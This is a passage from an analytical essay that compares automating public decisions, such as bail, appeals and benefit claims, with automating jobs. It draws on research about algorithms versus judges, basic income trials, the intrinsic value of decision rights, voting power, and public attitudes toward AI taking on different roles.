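They therefore added a test that needs no such guess. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed a share of defendants that was 13 percentage points higher, which reduced missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. By starting with the riskiest of the defendants whom the lenient judges released, they could have achieved the same reduction while raising that share by only 6.3 points. The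 researchers knew how these defendants behaved because the lenient judges had released them.

A second algorithm, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did. This suggests that the unrecorded details the judges reacted to, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood, mostly misled them. One version of the simulated policy also reduced the share of the jail population that was black or Hispanic, so the gains did not come from jailing more of these defendants. Even so, Kleinberg and colleagues expected algorithms to advise judges rather than replace them.

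*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, later examined how judges use such advice. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Some algorithms deserve less deference. In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, reported in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the widely used commercial tool COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly 65 per cent of the time. People recruited online, most with no expertise, were correct 62 per cent of the time using short descriptions.

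On this view, an accurate prediction matters only as a means to good results, so a supporter should also be careful about what these percentages measure. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. A defendant who stays out of jail but loses a job because of repeated court dates counts as a success in the New York data.

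### Newer comparisons in law and medicine

Unlike bail judges, who predict behaviour, appeal judges apply law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that had already been run with 31 US federal judges. Each decided an appeal in an imaginary war-crimes case, in which the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges, but GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

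The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture that Eric Posner gave in April 2026 on this and later experiments. In one, AI models and human judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner did not conclude that the models were better judges. He said that law students also follow rules rigidly, and that few people would want students on the bench. He wanted a human to decide cases close enough to go either way, so that people could argue about the decision.

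Other results from 2025 are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. Experienced members of the chamber found serious errors in the written judgments and would have disqualified one of them. Models have improved a great deal since, so this is weak evidence about current ones. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found signs that models grasp the concepts in a rule rather than simply memorising answers. It concluded that the lack of a human touch need not make judgements about rule violations worse.

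Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested an AI system on 304 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, letting it ask questions and order tests one at a time. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that the best version diagnosed about 85 per cent correctly. Practising doctors who tried some of the cases averaged 20 per cent, though they had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI. Clinics mostly see simpler cases than these, but the gap is still very large.

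The medical result is easier to interpret than the legal ones because a patient has one illness or another, whatever the doctor thinks. In law, even an accurate imitation of a judge is open to dispute. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could predict exactly how a good judge would rule, because its ruling would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Someone who cares only about results will reply that the defendant loses nothing if the ruling is the same. That reply is strong for any single case, but it depends on the AI continuing to match the good judge in cases unlike the old ones.

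### Who chooses which results count

Whether GPT-4o did better than the judges in Posner and Saran's experiment depends on whether a judge should be open to sympathy. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes the newspaper's remark that the finding could show either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. In New York, the legislature had made the choice by telling judges to consider only flight risk. If it had also asked them to weigh a defendant's job and children, the algorithm would have needed a different target.

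People also make such choices when they label the data. *Judging facts, judging norms* compares two ways of labelling examples to train a machine that enforces rules. Suppose a landlord bans aggressive dogs. One group of people can record whether each photograph shows an aggressive-looking dog, and another can judge whether the dog breaks the rule. The two groups give different answers, and machines trained on their labels reach different verdicts. Whoever chooses which kind of label to use therefore helps to decide which dogs the landlord turns away.

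Supporters of the view can accept all this and still argue, like Sætra, that people should set the goals and delegate the means to machines. This division works well for some problems. A city that wants traffic to flow with few casualties can decide how much delay it would accept to prevent an injury, then let a program time the lights.

Goals can conflict in the benefits office. Suppose officials can adjust the machine's strictness. On the strict setting it makes 20 errors a day, wrongly refusing 15 claims and wrongly paying five. On the lenient setting it makes 25, wrongly refusing five and wrongly paying 20. A minister who asks for the fewest errors gets the strict setting. But the lenient setting prevents ten wrongful refusals a day and adds 15 wrongful payments, so it is better if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment. Parliaments seldom specify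 how bad one error is relative to the other. If the engineers leave the machine to minimise errors, they are treating both kinds as equally bad.

Sætra's council could settle that number, but not every question in advance. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on two handicaps of anyone who makes rules for the future: "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Hart's example, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), was a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule-makers had cars in mind and had never considered whether they wanted quiet more than they wanted children to enjoy themselves. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, they have to decide, and Hart said that deciding makes their original aim more definite.

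A machine that decides about the toy car settles part of the goal as well as the means. A model that understands rules as well as a person does could make a sensible choice, so vagueness is not a technical barrier to delegation. But it is hard to say that the machine got the right result when the people it serves had not yet decided on the aim they would judge it by. Better models would not remove this problem, which arises even if only results matter.

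The most promising repair is to let people keep setting goals as cases arise. Caputo describes alignment methods in which people decide sample cases and a model extends the pattern, and he notes that some agents already consult their users when their instructions don't cover a case. He admits that experts choose which features of the sample cases to vary, and that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the pattern, so he wants the public to deliberate about that too.

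In the benefits office, this would mean sending staff the claims on which the goals give no clear answer. If these make up one claim in ten and each takes an hour, the office needs 12 or 13 people to decide them, about half the original staffing for decisions, which was equivalent to 25 posts. Child benefit would need far fewer people than social assistance. The number would also depend on how well the machine identifies claims that the goals do not settle, since any it wrongly classifies as routine would never reach a person.

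## Can income or better decisions make up for what is lost?

For someone who cares only about results, good enough results can make up for any loss. Many people who resist automated government accept this for jobs but not for decisions. They argue that a wage matters for what it buys, so the state can make up for a dismissed clerk's loss by paying the clerk the same amount. But part of the value of authority over one's own life lies in exercising it oneself, which nobody can do for someone else. On this argument, a rich enough society could automate every job and compensate people for their lost wages, but it could not compensate them for losing their say in decisions.

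Politicians have begun to discuss such payments. In *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, written for a network that promotes basic income, Mureithi (2026) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has long been wary of the idea but now thinks it deserves serious consideration.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of compensation in *Theories of Compensation* (1989). The first gives people a new means to the same end, as when an insurer replaces a stolen car. The second leaves the original end unmet and offers something else of value, as when an airline makes a passenger miss a funeral and gives her a free holiday. A basic income is the first kind of compensation for a lost wage. If people also wanted company or a sense of purpose from their jobs, the money is more like the second kind. Similarly, a more accurate machine gives a claimant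 another way to get the right benefit, but it offers only the second kind of compensation to someone who wanted to make the decision.

### What people lose along with a job

The wage itself is expensive to replace. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms were struggling. Their long-term losses averaged 25 per cent of earnings a year, and even those who found work at similar firms had large losses. A clerk who earned $40,000 and now earns $30,000 will have lost $150,000 after 15 years. If she finds no work at all, a basic income of $1,000 a month replaces less than a third of her old salary.

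Some displaced workers also die sooner. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s with death records. Among men with long service, mortality in the year after they lost their jobs was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. If four in 1,000 men would ordinarily die in a year, that means two to four extra deaths per 1,000. The effect shrank quickly, but 20 years later the men's yearly risk of death was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that if the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier.

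People in poor health may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would exaggerate the measured effect of job loss on health. Studying workplace closures reduces this problem because everyone has to leave. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) examined all the workplaces that closed in Sweden in 1987 and 1988, and found that men's mortality rose by 44 per cent over the next four years, with no overall rise among women. Sweden's generous unemployment insurance did not prevent this harm, though it may have limited it.

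Lost income probably accounts for part of the harm. *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2007), an earlier version of the Pennsylvania study, found that lower and less stable earnings could explain an important fraction of the extra deaths. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, 2009), a review of more than 300 studies, found that about 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of employed people. The gap was wider in countries with weak unemployment protection, which also suggests that money matters. Studies that followed people over time indicated that the gap exists partly because unemployment causes distress, and not only because distressed people are more likely to be unemployed.

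Comparing people with the same income can show what unemployment takes away besides money. Frey and Stutzer (1999), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, analysed interviews with 6,134 residents of Switzerland from 1992. With household income held constant, unemployed people were 21 percentage points less likely than employed people to call themselves completely satisfied with life. The gap between the highest and lowest income groups was only about seven points. Part of the gap between unemployed and employed people may arise because unhappy people find it harder to keep a job.

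An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh avoids that problem. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive weekly cash, do paid work of equal value, or join a control group that got neither. Work improved psychosocial well-being, which includes such things as stress and self-worth, substantially more than cash did. When asked, 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. In the 2021 version of the study, Hussam and colleagues reported that cash alone brought no such improvement and that men got most of the benefit from working.

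This is the clearest evidence that a job can be worth more to people than its wage, but the setting was extreme. Hussam and colleagues explain that Bangladesh bars these refugees from formal employment and restricts their movement, so many have nothing to do all day. A clerk who loses a job in Helsinki has other ways to spend the time, such as joining a choir or enrolling at a college.

Spencer (2022), in *Automation and Well-Being*, lists what a basic income cannot supply: a chance to use skills, a sense of achievement and the company of colleagues. But he adds that part of the pain of unemployment comes from the expectation that adults should work, and that a generous income paid to everyone could weaken this expectation. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found support for this idea in *Changing Identity* (2014). They tracked unemployed Germans who reached retirement and found that their satisfaction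 with life rose markedly, although little changed in their daily lives except that they could call themselves retired instead of unemployed.

### What basic income trials have found

The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger payment raised the average household's income by 40 per cent. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share in the labour force was 4.1 percentage points lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their well-being improved in the first year but was no better than the comparison group's in the second and third. *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed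 income programs* (Karoub, 2024) reports that the money did not appear to improve their health.

A German trial found a much larger and longer-lasting benefit. It gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. According to WU Vienna, one of the universities involved, they hardly changed their working hours, and their life satisfaction rose by 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 66th percentile. The effect did not fade during the trial. Bohmann, Fiedler and Kasy found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* that recipients also felt more autonomous, and that the gains in mental health and well-being persisted 18 months after the payments stopped.

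The researchers explain in UBIE's *Debunking the Social Hammock Myth* that the German recipients lived alone and did not have to share the money, which raised their incomes by 46 to 110 per cent. This may partly explain why the results differed from the American ones, though with only 122 recipients, chance could also have played a part. The finding about autonomy counts against the argument that money can replace wages but not authority. If an unconditional income lets people refuse a bad job or leave a bad flat, it also gives them more say over their own lives.

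Neither trial shows what happens when an income replaces a job, because most recipients did not lose a job. The Frankfurt School (2025), a business school, notes that the German study chose people who were in work. In the American trial, 42 per cent of the sample had no job at the outset, but the payments did not match a wage they had lost.

Other trials leave the same question open. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the four largest randomised ones with published employment results, payments reduced the share of people employed by 3.2 percentage points on average, but most pilots were small and lost touch with many participants. The AI Dividend, a pilot that began in March 2026, is more relevant because it pays people who have lost work to AI. It covers only 25 to 50 workers for a year, according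 to Thubron's *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI*, and it has not published results.

An experiment in Finland came closer to testing the effect of the stigma that Spencer describes. In 2017 and 2018, the benefits agency Kela paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about as much as their basic unemployment benefit, but let them keep it if they found work and did not make them prove they were looking. In the 2020 evaluation, recipients rated their lives at an average of 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for other unemployed people. Fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey, and contented ones may have been more likely to reply. Still, money alone does not easily explain the difference, because both groups started with similar benefits, and not having to justify themselves to a clerk may have helped recipients.

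So an income can replace purchasing power, and it may prevent some illness and shame. The Bangladeshi results suggest that it does much less for people who miss having something useful to do. A job guarantee addresses that loss directly, and *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) discusses the German trial alongside the Austrian one at Marienthal. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner's *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2023) found that participants there gained a structured day, company and social standing as well as money, though their physical health did not change. Replacing the wage therefore does not replace everything a job provides, but people can get the other benefits without a job, as retired people often do.

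### What people will pay to decide for themselves

To test whether people value authority for its own sake, researchers have to separate the wish to decide from the wish for a good result. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) did this with a two-part experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

In one part, a participant could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let a partner make both choices. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. The participant named the lowest effort from the partner that would make giving up control worthwhile. At that level, the participant should have found keeping control and giving it up equally attractive. Each option amounted to a gamble with known prizes and odds. In the other part, the participant put a price on the same two gambles, but nobody chose a project or an effort level.

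If people cared only about money, the two prices should have matched. Suppose a participant prices the gamble that came with control at 30 francs and the one that came without it at 35. She had treated them as equal when the first included control, so she must have valued control at about five francs. On average, participants priced the gamble without control about 17 per cent higher. Most of them put some value on deciding, and that value rose with the stakes.

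The experiment supports the claim that people value making decisions themselves, independently of what they gain from it. It also measures that value in money. A participant who would not give up control for a gamble worth 10 per cent more might well do so for one worth 30 per cent more, and the extra money would then compensate for the lost control. But risking small sums in a laboratory is very different from choosing a spouse or a religion, and some people might refuse any offer to give up those choices.

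People seem similarly reluctant to hand decisions to a machine. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) found that people delegated too little to both AI and human agents, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were somewhat readier to delegate to the AI, so distrust of machines cannot be the main reason. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants in a negotiation could consult an AI adviser or let an AI delegate act for them. The delegate produced the highest gains, but 44 per cent preferred the adviser and only 19 per cent the delegate. This preference is not fixed, however. In Schaap's three experiments on financial and romantic decisions, people weighed control against benefits differently in each.

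These results fit some losses better than others. A clerk who used to decide claims, or a person who asks an AI agent to deal with a landlord, gives up a decision that was theirs. A claimant never had authority to decide her own claim, so she does not lose that authority when a machine takes over the clerk's decision. The experiments are also weak evidence about voting. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) repeated this kind of research in France and Japan, and tested whether people wanted control because they liked power, disliked depending on others' choices, or wanted to rely on themselves. Only self-reliance had a significant effect, and voters have very little self-reliance in an election, because the result depends on millions of other people.

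### Referendums and satisfaction in Switzerland

Evidence about public decisions comes mainly from Switzerland, whose 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6, based on factors such as how many signatures a proposal needs and how long citizens have to collect them. After adjusting for income, age, employment and other differences, they found that each extra point raised the share of residents who were completely satisfied with life by 2.8 percentage points. That amounts to a difference of 11 percentage points between Geneva, which scored 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft, which scored 5.69.

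The same survey allows a rough comparison with losing a job. On the ten-point satisfaction scale, unemployment lowered a person's score by 1.57, more than three times the effect of living under Geneva's rules instead of Basel-Landschaft's. But rules affect everyone. By these figures, putting 100 residents under Geneva's rules would cost as much satisfaction in total as putting 29 of them out of work. (The calculation treats both figures as pure effects, which is generous, and every canton also holds ordinary elections.)

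Direct democracy could raise satisfaction either because it leads to better policies or because people like taking part. To separate these explanations, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live with the policies but cannot vote in referendums. An extra point on the index of direct democracy raised the share of completely satisfied people by 3.4 percentage points among citizens but only 1.0 among foreigners. They concluded that about two-thirds of the benefit comes from being able to take part. In their own test, however, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the two-thirds estimate is only tentative.

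The main result is in doubt too. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker referendum rights, and their residents report lower satisfaction, possibly for cultural reasons. Frey and Stutzer tried to control for each canton's language and still found an effect. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer data and controlled more carefully for language and religion. It found no robust relationship between direct democracy and satisfaction after controlling for language, and none within the language groups.

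Benjamin Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) gives better evidence because the study assigned the decision rules at random. In 49 Indonesian villages due to receive money for a project such as a road or well, either a meeting of local representatives chose the project or all the villagers voted. The two procedures selected fairly similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute. People can evidently value taking part in a decision apart from its effect on the outcome. But a villager voting on a well has far more influence over the result than a voter in a national election.

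### The chance that one vote decides an election

A single vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. Suppose each of *N* other people votes for one of two parties by tossing a fair coin. With four other voters there are 16 equally likely ways to vote, and six of them produce a tie. For a large even number of voters, the chance is

$$P(\text{tie})=\binom{N}{N/2}\frac{1}{2^N}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

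With 10 million other voters, this chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 4,000. If a victory for one party would be worth $10,000 to the voter, her vote is worth about $2.50, which a clerk paid $20 an hour earns in under eight minutes.

Treating votes as coin tosses makes close results much more likely than they are in most real elections. The table shows how quickly the chance falls under other assumptions.

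| How the 10 million others vote | Chance of a tie | Value of a vote if the result is worth $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1 in 4,000 | $2.50 |
| One party's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent | 1 in 1 million | 1 cent |
| Each has a 50.1 per cent chance of backing the same party | 1 in 2 trillion | Almost nothing |

In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. They put the chance at about 1 in 10 million for voters in a few closely divided states.

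For a person's material interests, then, losing a wage is far worse than losing a vote. The comparison changes for someone who votes for other people's sake. If the better party would benefit each of 15 million inhabitants by $1,000, a 1 in 1 million chance of deciding the election is worth $15,000 to the country. This gives the country a reason to want the voter to keep her vote, provided she can tell which party is better, but her own share of the expected benefit is a tenth of a cent.

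### Equal standing and joint power

Defenders of participation usually reply that the purpose of a vote, unlike that of a wage, is not material benefit. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that democracy matters because it prevents some citizens from having a lower status than others. Suppose a country took the vote away from left-handed people and sent each of them a cheque for $2.50. The cheque would cover their expected material loss, but they would still rightly be furious, because the law would have made them inferior citizens.

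The reply explains why a tiny chance of deciding an election does not make a vote worthless. It is weaker against a machine that takes a decision away from everybody, since no citizen then has more votes than another. It would still apply if a few officials or engineers controlled the machine, but giving citizens equal control might be enough to meet the objection. Jobs also confer standing, as suggested by the Germans who felt better once they could call themselves retired. Someone who is out of work while everyone else has a job may feel a shame that she would not feel if hardly anyone had one. Automation therefore seems to threaten equal standing most when it takes jobs or votes from some people and leaves them to others.

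Another reply is that votes have power collectively. Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever suffered a major famine, because a government that faces voters and newspapers has a strong reason to prevent one. Indian voters as a group can take credit for preventing famine, even though no individual voter can.

Adding up what each vote is worth to its owner leaves out this power. In the coin-toss election, a buyer who paid all 10 million voters $2.50 each would spend $25 million. If the result is worth $10,000 to each voter, the buyer would control something worth up to $100 billion. The voters would together have made a terrible bargain, even though each sale was fair on its own. This is a good reason to ban the sale of votes, and to be suspicious when a government offers each citizen a small convenience in return for automating a public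 decision.

The appeal to joint power rests on what the vote achieves, so it does not rule out compensating citizens for losing it. Someone who judges by results can answer that a machine that prevented famines just as reliably would be an adequate substitute. But citizens would need some way to make sure that the machine, or whoever ran it, kept preventing them. A basic income raises the same problem. Workers who have lost their leverage would depend on their votes to stop a later government from cutting the payment, so the income can securely replace their wages only if they keep their say in government.

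## Do people judge the two kinds of automation differently?

Many of the arguments so far depend on what people object to. Defenders of human authority assume that claimants would resent even a correct ruling from a machine, while those who favour compensating workers assume that a dismissed clerk mostly misses the wage. Psychologists and pollsters have studied reactions to both kinds of automation, though seldom in the same study. Most people object to some uses of machines more than others. They mainly want to keep humans in jobs that involve judging or looking after another person, and some of those jobs consist of labour rather than decisions.

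### Machines that decide about life and liberty

The best-known experiments predate chatbots. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked online participants in the United States and Canada about decisions with someone's life or liberty at stake. Each participant read about either a human or a machine making the decision, and rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for the human or machine to make it.

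| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People evidently objected to more than bad results, since they rated the machine lower even when the child recovered. In the missile study, which randomly varied the outcome, success raised the ratings of the human and the machine by similar amounts. Participants also thought the machines had a limited ability to think and almost no ability to feel, and these perceptions statistically explained part of the gap. Yet when Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it claim to feel emotions, people did not find its decisions more permissible.

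Accuracy affected people's judgements only when they could compare a doctor with a computer. Given a choice between a doctor and a computer that both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 per cent of the time, 72 per cent chose it. But among participants who rated only one decider, the higher success rate made no significant difference. In another study, 64 out of 100 people wanted decision support, in which a doctor decides with the computer's advice, while 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and four wanted the computer to decide alone.

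Later research has not settled how general the aversion is. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pooled experiments with 76,142 participants, found that consumers were only slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. It also argued that the aversion changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The gaps in the table are several times larger, which may mean that people treat grave moral decisions as a special case. Findings about those decisions also conflict. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes research in which people found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and other research in which they judged both alike.

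Bigman and Gray's studies show that people dislike machines making certain decisions. But the studies did not cover machines that take jobs, such as robot welders, so they cannot show that people dislike machines making decisions more than machines taking jobs.

### Enforcing a rule and making one

People are more willing to let a machine enforce a moral rule than write one. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that checked their suppliers for labour abuses. Participants were somewhat more inclined to buy the company's shoes if an AI did the checking than if an executive did (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale). They thought the AI had less reason to cheat.

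In a final experiment, 302 Americans rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes in each of the two roles, using a slider from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 47 for enforcing standards the company had already adopted and 34 for defining them. People still leaned slightly towards the human as an enforcer, so this result only partly reverses the earlier findings.

The difference resembles Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding, which follows from a rule, and choosing, which does not. It also suggests that Rama's case for Diella, that a machine has no personal interests, has some popular appeal. But participants may trust this reasoning too much, since an AI can serve the interests of whoever built it. When Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI had previously put profit before ethics, those participants still suspected it less than a person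 with the same record.

### Jobs people would protect from a better machine

Simon Friis and James Riley compared a much wider range of jobs in *Performance or Principle* (2025). They surveyed 2,357 American adults, matched to the population on characteristics such as age and ethnicity. The participants gave 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, about ten per person and 25 per occupation.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes how participants rated each occupation twice, once for today's AI and once for an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. Objections that disappear in the second rating were about performance, and those that remain may be about principle. Friis and Riley also used a scale from 1 to 7 to measure moral repugnance, the sense that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

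According to the abstract quoted in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), the public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with today's AI and 58 per cent with a better AI. Another 12 per cent stayed off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. People were reluctant to automate the remaining 30 per cent or so, but didn't find it repugnant.

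Automating the work of clergy scored highest for repugnance at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. Administrative law judges, adjudicators and hearing officers, who rule on matters such as benefit claims, were next at 5.62. File clerks scored 2.17. So people would hardly mind a machine that files benefit claims, but many would find one that decides them repugnant. This contrast is the clearest evidence that people judge the two kinds of automation differently.

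The other scores fit that distinction less well. Priests, childminders and athletes (5.52) have no public authority over anyone, while transportation planners, who help decide where roads and buses go, scored only 2.38. Respondents seem to care more about whether a person's presence is part of what the job provides than about who holds authority. Spectators at a sprint, for example, want to see people race each other, so a faster machine would not be a substitute.

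Friis and Riley asked about whole occupations, so their results don't show whether people object to a machine washing the cups at a nursery or only to one comforting the children. They also didn't ask respondents about their own jobs. In SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), Riley warns that people may become less comfortable once automation happens and they have more at stake.

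Other researchers have found a more general hostility to AI among some Americans. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary of work by de Mello and colleagues, in which most opponents of AI said they would not change their minds if it proved safe and beneficial. A single underlying attitude best explained people's moral views of AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, so people who object strongly to one use tend to object strongly to the others. They may still object to some uses more than others, which is compatible with Friis and Riley's ranking. An earlier version of the work, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, found that most participants did not oppose using AI.

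### How much involvement workers want

Workers know their own jobs better than the public does, and they can judge one task at a time. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers and 52 AI experts rated the same 844 tasks that people do on computers.

Workers said how much they wanted an AI system to do each task for them completely, after thinking about whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job. On average they favoured automation for 46 per cent of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, they favoured it for only 17 per cent.

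They also placed each task on the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels. The examples below apply it to the benefits office.

| Level | How AI and the worker share the task | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI does it alone | Filing a form |
| H2 | AI needs minimal human input to do its best | Drafting a routine letter |
| H3 | They are equal partners and do better together than either alone | Working out a complicated income |
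| H4 | AI needs human input to complete it | Assessing a doubtful medical certificate |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Calming a distressed claimant |

Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and only editors mostly chose H5. For 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts rated the tasks in early 2025, so the gap has probably widened as AI has improved.

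Workers in the survey rated how much collaboration they thought they would need to complete the task effectively, which is not quite the same as how much they wanted. The scale also measures involvement rather than authority. A clerk who spends all day gathering facts for a machine would score high on it, even if the machine makes the decision. A manager can have the authority to reject the machine's proposal and still score low, because reading it takes only a glance. Workers who choose H3 may therefore want interesting work, a say in the result, or both.

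Interviews give some idea of their reasons. When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI, 28 per cent voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45 per cent distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23 per cent feared losing their jobs and 16 per cent had concerns grouped under a lack of human qualities, such as wanting to keep control of decisions. The researchers acknowledge that workers who feared for their jobs may have kept quiet about it.

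### Trusting AI with public decisions

People can trust a chatbot's answers about a tax form without wanting it to set the tax, so surveys that show high trust in AI do not necessarily show support for machine government. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reports a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project in which 58 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But only 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives.

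The comparison also depends on how people feel about politicians. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) found that 68 per cent of people think voting influences what the government does, but only 31 per cent think people like them have a say. People who feel they have no say now may not expect to lose much if a machine makes the decisions instead.

*A quarter of Europeans trust AI more than politicians* (Landi, 2019) reported a survey by Spain's IE University in which a quarter of Europeans would rather have AI make important political decisions, while 56 per cent feared that robots could replace most human jobs. In 2021 the same university asked about giving some parliamentary seats to an AI, and answers differed widely by country. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, but 69 per cent of people in Britain and 60 per cent in the United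 States were against. Because the question did not explain how an AI legislator would work, many respondents may have based their answers on their opinion of their existing legislators.

When a survey describes AI's role more precisely, people seem to distinguish between AI that advises and AI that decides. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* found that people in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines.

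The people a system will affect may also judge it differently from the public as a whole. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept AI that made benefit decisions faster but less accurately. The public generally tolerated a modest loss of accuracy, but claimants were less willing to accept AI. People who were not claiming benefits overestimated claimants' willingness, even when paid for accurate guesses. A government that relied on a poll of all taxpayers to design its benefits office could therefore misjudge what claimants would accept.

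### What politicians talk about

Politicians have so far said little about AI and work, and most of it has been favourable. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched these for words connected with AI and automation, which left 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model to pick out the speeches that concerned work and label what each speaker feared, hoped for and proposed. This left 5,317, or about one in 285 of all the speeches collected. A person also coded 538 speeches, and the model's classification of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the person's in 97.8 per cent of them.

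| What speakers proposed | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Promoting AI and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as income support or shorter hours | 2.3% |

Politicians proposed controls on AI about nine times as often as compensation for its effects. This may reflect more concern about control than about lost jobs, but the categories don't separate the two cleanly. The regulation category includes limits on surveillance and a voice for workers, but also taxes on robots, which are often meant to save jobs. The category for speeches that treat AI as a threat covers both unemployment and loss of autonomy at work.

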